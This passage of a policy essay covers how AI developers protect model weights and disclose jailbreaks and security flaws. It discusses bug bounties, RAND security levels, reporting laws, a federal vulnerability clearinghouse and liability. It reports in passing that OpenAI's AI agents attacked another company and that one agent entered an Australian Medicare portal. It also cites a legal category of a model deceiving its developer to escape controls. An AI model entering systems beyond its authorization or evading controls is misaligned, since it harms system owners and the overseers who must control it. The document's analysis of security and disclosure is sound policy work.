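Neither team of intruders is known to have attacked the systems that hold the weights, so their failure to reach the weights shows little about how well OpenAI and Anthropic guard them. Infobae therefore goes too far in concluding that the models' defenses stopped the intruders. Its other conclusion, that AI companies guard their models heavily but their offices only as well as any other firm does, fits both cases.

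A better reason to think that weights are harder to steal than salaries is their size. Carlini and colleagues note that developers typically store each weight in 4 or 8 bits. A model with two trillion 8-bit weights would fill two terabytes and take almost two days to copy over a connection of 100 megabits a second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the servers holding the weights to one megabit a second, copying them would take about six months. In May 2025 Anthropic said that it had introduced limits of this kind.

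Such a limit gives staff time to notice an intruder before he has copied the whole model, though it doesn't fix any particular flaw. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day. That was too late to protect the salaries and messages, which take seconds to copy, but it could have been early enough to stop an intruder from copying all of a two-terabyte file.

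### What developers pay for these reports

Developers have long paid for ordinary security bugs, including those that could expose the weights, on clearer terms than they offer for jailbreaks. OpenAI publishes a standard contact file that points finders to its bounty page, its disclosure policy and an encryption key for sending details safely. The bounty covers only OpenAI's own flaws. India TV News' *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems* reports that Hacktron received $6,500 for the sign-in flaw but nothing from OpenAI for the one in Discourse, which was outside the programme.

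On 2 November OpenAI raised its rewards for reporting flaws. A critical flaw in ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex or its programming interface can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The top base reward, for exceptional findings, remains $100,000, but bonuses for clear reports and for regular contributors can raise the total to a new maximum of $172,000, according to Help Net Security. On average, the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled.

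Centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (2026) gives two of OpenAI's example rewards. A flaw that let an attacker take over an account with one click would earn $51,577, and one that exposed other people's conversations would earn $171,925. Neither example concerns weights, so a finder can't tell from them how much a flaw that exposed the weights would earn.

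The increase can make searching for flaws profitable. If a search costs $17,400, as in the estimate for Hacktron, a finder who receives $6,500 loses money even when success is certain. A $51,577 reward makes the search profitable on average if it succeeds more than about a third of the time, and a $172,000 reward does so if it succeeds more than about a tenth of the time. Hacktron presumably also wanted the publicity, which may have been worth more than either sum. Hacktron won't benefit from the new rates, because OpenAI is topping up only rewards from the 30 days before the announcement.

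Anthropic runs a programme for technical flaws through HackerOne, separate from its jailbreak bounty, and expects people who find flaws to disclose everything they did. Google's bounty for AI products, which advertises rewards of up to $20,000, covers model theft.

No company could outbid a government that wanted the weights of a leading model. A bounty works on people who would rather not sell to a government, by paying them for their time and giving them legal permission to look for flaws. It also depends on the company reading their reports. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) cites independent researchers who found ways to see OpenAI's internal messages, its code and users' chats, and who said the company disregarded them at first. OpenAI answered Hacktron promptly, so its handling of reports seems to have been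 uneven.

Centrum.cz reports that OpenAI has also hired Cathedral, which was recently in a dispute with Anthropic, to search OpenAI's systems for weak points and check the repairs. Under supervision, a hired team can inspect the servers that hold the weights, but it would be unwise for any company to give strangers that access.

### RAND's five levels

Outsiders can't tell from a list of repaired bugs how hard a model would be to steal. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), published by the American research institute RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues identified 38 kinds of attack that could expose weights, from software bugs to bribery. They also offered a scale of five security levels, based on the kind of attacker each should stop.

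| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
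| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would require help from national security agencies.

Hacktron used three people, three days and $3,000 of AI, which puts its operation near SL2. OpenAI's weights may still have had better than SL1 protection, because a company can guard its weights far better than its code. But the scale's budgets date from 2024, when most of the money would have paid for human work. If AI now does in three days what used to take two months, an attacker with an SL2 budget can attempt an operation that once needed an SL3 budget, and a developer whose security hasn't changed may have dropped a level.

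Developers' public statements are hard to place on RAND's scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that its new security standard was meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers without a state behind them, but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company. That is roughly SL3, with some doubt about whether it covers skilled insiders. In its safety framework that year, Google DeepMind recommended RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, without saying that it had met them.

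OpenAI has described its security in more general terms. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) lists measures OpenAI announced in August, including checking code with AI, searching its own systems for routes an attacker could take, isolating networks and restricting access. OpenAI also told Reuters, whose report The Indian Express carried, that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. Neither statement gives a security level, and a developer could truthfully say that it invests in stopping foreign spies even if it would fail to stop them.

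### Foreign states as readers

Anything a developer publishes about its security also reaches the governments most likely to attack it. Their interest in developers' secrets is real. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology for China. In October prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, who has not been convicted, with hiding a recorder in an executive meeting room. According to The Indian Express, he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for an AI venture. No software patch would address either case.

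Secrecy has also let companies avoid awkward questions. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details about GPT-4. According to GZERO Media's *oh btw openai got hacked and didnt tell us*, OpenAI told its staff but not the public. Five people told Reuters that some employees had warned for years that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information with relative ease. Customers and officials had not heard these warnings, so they could not question OpenAI about them.

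Publicity seems to have had some effect, since OpenAI announced its next internal security effort after Reuters asked about those warnings. Private reports and embarrassing incidents can also prompt a developer to act. OpenAI had already moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, after its own agents had attacked another company and Hacktron had reported its break-in.

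How much a foreign government gains depends on whether the developer claims a level of security, admits a gap or describes a specific flaw. The examples below are invented.

| What the developer publishes | Example | Value to outsiders | Value to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A level | "We can stop criminal groups but not the leading states" | A promise they can test against later events | Little |
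| A gap | "Too many employees can still reach the weights" | Knowledge of what needs fixing | A hint about where to look |
| A specific flaw | The faulty program and how to exploit it | Little before the repair, lessons for others afterwards | A way in, until the repair |

A developer can safely publish its security level. A capable intelligence service will already assume that it can get into most companies, and will learn more from one careful probe than from a published level. Publishing could direct it to the weakest company, but only if several companies have equally useful models. Outsiders learn more from the published level, because if a company claims SL3 and then loses its weights to a small criminal group, everyone can see that the claim was false or out of date.

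Disclosing a gap that is still open needs more care. A spy agency has probably already thought of recruiting an employee, so saying that too many employees can reach the weights gives it little help. Naming the team, the building or the system would save it real work. The developer can publish the kind of gap and the date by which it intends to close it, and share the details only with people who can check its progress. Anthropic made this kind of general disclosure in 2025 when it admitted that its standard did not cover targeted state attacks, and it is hard to see how a state could have used that information.

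A specific flaw should stay private until the developer has repaired it and looked for signs that someone used it. After that, publishing it does little harm if the flaw was in the developer's own servers. If it was in shared software, the software's maker has to publish enough for every user to install the repair, even though attackers will read the same notice. Small details can also reveal more when combined. A reader who collected the past year's reports on OpenAI would know that it keeps most of its code in one place and the weights elsewhere, and which systems its staff considered weak.

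Outsiders still cannot verify a claimed level. One answer is to give a few trusted outsiders access. In October Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access to its offices and systems much like an employee's, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Anthropic excluded its model designs, which it considered especially likely to leak. OpenAI ran a trial in which METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, assessed its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

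Neither arrangement was mainly a test of weight security, but such a test could work in the same way. The assessor would see the gaps and the specific flaws, but publish only the security level it judged the company to have reached. The assessor's computers would hold a list of ways into the company, so they would need at least as much protection as the weights. The company should be able to redact details that would help a thief, but not the level, because if it could hide a low result, outsiders might learn nothing from the assessment.

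## What must developers tell governments and the public?

A developer can decide which outsiders inspect its security and what they may publish, but laws in the European Union, California and New York require it to report certain events. Nearly all of these laws apply only after something has gone wrong, so a developer that learns of a dangerous jailbreak usually doesn't have to disclose it if nobody has used it.

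### Flaws, near misses and incidents

Suppose a researcher sends a developer a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. If nobody else has used it, the developer has only a flaw to report. If a criminal uses the jailbreak to get instructions and the police arrest him before he acts, that is a near miss. If he poisons someone, it is an incident.

Incident reports help officials limit damage and prevent a repeat, while flaw reports could help them prevent the first attack. But flaws are far more numerous than incidents. FAR.AI's red-teamer produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 alone, and an official who received a report on each would learn little from most of them. A duty to report flaws therefore needs a severity threshold, and the industry had no agreed scale for setting one when legislators wrote these laws.

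### What each law covers

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Covers an unexploited flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office, sometimes national authorities | None required | No |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office | None required | Not directly |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 | National response team and the EU cybersecurity agency | Affected users | No, but voluntary reports are possible |
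| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; other authorities in urgent cases | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No announcement by the developer | No |

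The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death; serious damage to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

The code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, and it adds deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. Developers that sign the code also give the AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, and update it if they have reason to think the explanation no longer holds. A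 universal jailbreak could require an update before anyone has used it. Of these rules, this one comes closest to covering the researcher's case, but the developer decides whether an update is needed.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. They apply to manufacturers of "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU. Whether a hosted model counts depends partly on how people access it. A model available only through a website or a programming interface is normally a service, which falls under other laws instead. A phone app is a product, however, and the Act also covers remote processing that the manufacturer provides and the product can't work without. The Act could therefore cover the model behind a chatbot app.

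Even then, a jailbreak may not count as a vulnerability under the Act, because a user who talks a chatbot into helping him hasn't broken into anyone's device. A prompt injection that lets a stranger read someone's files easily fits the definition. The duty also applies only when the manufacturer has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, so a researcher's test doesn't trigger it.

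California's SB 53 sets a higher bar for reporting. The critical safety incidents that developers must report include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They also include loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights, but only if these cause death or injury. A developer therefore need not report the theft of a model's weights if nobody has yet been hurt. Only one kind of incident must be reported even if it causes no harm. This is when a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

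According to the California Legislature's summary, SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. These summaries are confidential and could mention flaws that have caused no harm, but they don't cover risks from the public's use of a model.

New York almost imposed a broader rule. The version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 would have required developers to report events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, including unauthorised access to its weights, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. An amending bill, published on the New York State Senate's website, repealed that version before it took effect. The lawyers Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the replacement adopts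 some of California's key definitions but keeps the shorter deadline.

The reporting forms work for incidents but not for flaws that nobody has exploited. According to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, a New York report includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. California reports include the same four things. An unused jailbreak has no incident date, and the forms don't require instructions for reproducing a flaw or a list of the other models it affects. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents in both states, but a researcher who has found an unused jailbreak has no such incident to report.

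The public will learn even less than the officials. California lets its officials share reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The public gets an anonymised annual summary, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips's *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Developers must also publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. These documents describe how a developer looks for flaws and protects its weights, but the law doesn't require it to list the flaws it has found.

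### The Medicare portal

Without a deadline, a developer may take days or weeks to tell a government about an incident. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, at least ten days later and as many as 40 if it found out at the start of August.

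A 72-hour deadline running from OpenAI's discovery would have brought the warning forward by at least a week. California's 15-day deadline would have brought it forward only if OpenAI learned of the access before 26 August. But none of the rules in the table clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia anything. The reports they require go to the developer's regulators or, under the Cyber Resilience Act, to users of the product, not to the owner of a computer system that an AI agent has entered.

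Only the Australian authorities could repair the portal or search its records for other intruders. If the agent got in through a weakness, it may have stayed open until they heard from OpenAI. OpenAI presumably needed time to work out what its agent had done, but it could have sent a short warning first and the details later, as the Cyber Resilience Act requires of manufacturers.

The starting point of a deadline matters as much as its length. No deadline that begins with the developer's knowledge would have helped between June and August. New York's 72 hours start even later, when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer could investigate for a month before reaching that conclusion and still report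 on time. The repealed version also started the clock when a developer learned enough to form a reasonable belief that one had occurred, which would have left less room for delay.

### The federal clearinghouse

The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary reports. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could choose whether to take part. The clearinghouse would coordinate searches for software vulnerabilities, confirm those reported to it, and help distribute patches.

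The section concerns flaws that AI finds in other software and doesn't mention jailbreaks or other flaws in AI models. Section 3 deals with the models themselves, but it provides only for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Under its terms, Section 3 can't be used to create a mandatory licence.

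The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle, and said it had already begun to receive and prioritise vulnerabilities. Officials would not name the companies involved, CNN reported (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). In August CISA and the Treasury added software that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Suitable reports then become cases in VINCE, the platform CISA uses for coordinated disclosure (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*).

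This system could plausibly handle a prompt injection in a commercial product, but it is not obviously suited to a weapons jailbreak, since it has no biologists to judge the model's answers and no patch to distribute to users.

Even on the software side, outside experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown, though they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that in October the White House left CISA out of its next AI security project. That seems a poor choice, since CISA has the most experience of handling vulnerability reports.

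The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) objects to sending code to a federal clearinghouse for approval and favors giving defenders broad access to AI tools instead. Gold Eagle is voluntary, and CISA describes it as an additional channel, so the objection is weaker than it would be if companies had to wait for the government before fixing anything.

### Anthropic's promises

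Anthropic has gone further than the executive order. On 30 June, as the government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, Anthropic promised to investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and to notify "appropriate government counterparts". It also promised to give officials its reports on malicious users before publishing them, and to join the clearinghouse. It offered officials earlier access to test its most capable new models and their safeguards, with help from its engineers.

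Anthropic's promise to report significant jailbreaks covers flaws as well as incidents, since a jailbreak can be significant before anyone has misused it. But Anthropic set no deadline, named no agency to receive the reports, and did not define "significant". If it used its own severity scale, Amazon's technique would probably have scored zero, so Anthropic might not have had to report the jailbreak that led to the promise. It could fix this by naming the severity level that requires a report and the number of hours it has to file one. The promise also covers reports only to the US government, although people use Anthropic's models in many other countries.

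Nobody outside the government can easily tell whether Anthropic is keeping its promise to notify officials of flaws, because it didn't promise to publish even the number of notifications. It called for regulation that would bind all leading developers equally. Such regulation would remove the disadvantage Anthropic now has in telling officials about flaws in its systems when a competitor may not.

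### The process CNAS proposes

CNAS wants the government to have a permanent procedure for jailbreaks. Two agencies would run it: the NSA, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. They would meet developers every month to find out whether attackers or defenders currently had the advantage. A new jailbreak would then go through these steps:

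1. The agencies receive the report through one central channel.
2. They reproduce the jailbreak and try variations on it.
3. They test it on other companies' models.
4. They grade it on CNAS's four criteria of universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion.
5. They pass what they have learned to other parts of the government.
6. They choose a response that matches the grade.
7. They authorise publication in a form that limits the risk.

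The mildest response is to patch the model. Stronger ones are redesigning the safeguards, limiting access to people who have proved their identity, and taking the model offline. The government could also protect the likely targets. If a jailbreak made it easier to attack hospitals' computers, for example, officials could help hospitals secure them while the developer worked on the model.

The second and third steps would have helped most in the Fable 5 dispute. Officials would have run Amazon's technique themselves, on Fable 5 and on its competitors, before deciding how serious it was. CNAS claims only that the process would give officials a reliable account of the threat, not that it would settle their decision.

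CNAS proposes no duty to report and no deadlines, so the agencies would learn only what developers and finders chose to tell them. It also doesn't say how a finder could appeal if the agencies refused to authorise publication. CAISI could build on its existing tests of Anthropic's safeguards, but the agencies would need the companies' permission to test every company's models with live jailbreaks. Without it, the agencies' accounts would look like an attacker's.

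No agency has publicly set up this process. Gold Eagle resembles its first steps, but for software vulnerabilities.

### Does a record of flaws create liability?

A jailbreak report can become evidence against the developer that receives it. In a negligence case, the injured person generally has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. If the developer's staff read about a jailbreak in March and someone used it to hurt people in May, the developer would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. Scholars cited by Barton-Cooper and Gleave warned that developers may therefore keep fewer records. Developers may also avoid creating a reporting channel at all.

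Whether ignorance pays depends on how well the developer can fix the flaw. Let q be the chance that someone uses an unpatched flaw to cause harm, and r the chance that remains after a patch. Let a be the chance that the developer has to pay damages if it has no record of the flaw, and b the chance if it has one. Leaving aside the cost of the patch, and assuming the same damages in both cases, the developer does better to read the report and act on it if:

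r × b < q × a

If a patch removes 90% of the danger, reading the report is cheaper for the developer than ignoring it, unless the record of having read it makes the developer more than ten times as likely to lose in court. If the patch removes only 20%, ignoring the report is cheaper once the record makes a loss more than 1.25 times as likely. Fear of liability should therefore deter developers most from learning about flaws they can't fix well, which include many jailbreaks.

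But a developer that refuses to read reports may not be able to claim in court that it didn't know about a flaw. The automatic reply to Barton-Cooper's email, for example, shows that xAI received it. A jury might think worse of a company that ignored a warning than of one that tried to act on it. Records of quick repairs can also help a developer show that it took care.

Legislators can reduce the remaining risk. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, notifying the authorities does not in itself increase a company's liability. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, Berman and Oberfield (2025) expect that developers in New York will be able to limit their exposure by stating in a report what they controlled and what others controlled. New York's RAISE Act also gives individuals no right to sue for breaches of it, though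 that doesn't prevent ordinary negligence claims.

These protections should cover the report but not the conduct behind it. If reporting a flaw excused a developer from fixing it, the developer could notify the government and leave the public exposed.

### Can governments be trusted with flaws?

A government may want to use a flaw instead of having it fixed. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and built an attack on it. The attack leaked in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry worm used it to disable computers around the world, including many in English hospitals. Since 2021, China has required companies to report vulnerabilities in their network products to a ministry within 48 hours, even if nobody has exploited them. Security researchers suspect that the country's intelligence services use the reports.

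American officials decide case by case whether to disclose the flaws they find. Anthropic quotes the government's position that responsible disclosure is "clearly in the national interest" in the vast majority of cases. The exceptions can cause great damage, as when the WannaCry attack exploited a flaw the government had kept secret.

US agencies are probably less tempted to keep quiet about a jailbreak of an American model. They can ask Anthropic for the less restricted Mythos 5, so they have little reason to break into Fable 5. They might still keep quiet about a jailbreak that works on a foreign company's model, or one that lets them watch the foreign spies who use it. The best protection is to tell the developer before the agencies or at the same time, because an agency can't keep a flaw open once the developer can patch it. CNAS could add this rule to its process, where it matters more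 because the NSA has a central role.

Intruders can also steal what developers tell governments. In November 2026 they breached systems at FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau (Federal News Network, *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident*, 2026). Banking regulators were soon defending their own security before Congress (Bracken, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, 2026). The Treasury also leads Gold Eagle, though neither report suggests that the intruders reached it. In 2023 dozens of security experts warned that a collection of unpatched flaws reported under the Cyber Resilience Act would attract spies. The final law lets national authorities delay passing on a report for good security reasons.

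Most officials, like most other people who receive a report of a jailbreak, don't need the prompt that produces it. A notice could tell them which model is affected, what subject the jailbreak concerns, how severe it is and when a fix is expected. The few people who reproduce the jailbreak could test it on the developer's computers.

Developers who fear that the government will overreact can point to the recent export-control order on Fable 5, which came only ten days after an executive order that stressed voluntary cooperation. A developer that saw this happen to a competitor might well decide to tell the government as little as possible.

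Silence would not have protected Anthropic, though, because the government heard about the jailbreak from Amazon. A developer that reports a flaw first can include its own tests, a comparison with other models and a plan for the patch, so officials don't have to rely on a competitor's account. Officials could encourage such reports by committing to reproduce a jailbreak before restricting a model. In an emergency they might have to act sooner, but they could let the restriction expire after a few days unless their own tests supported it.
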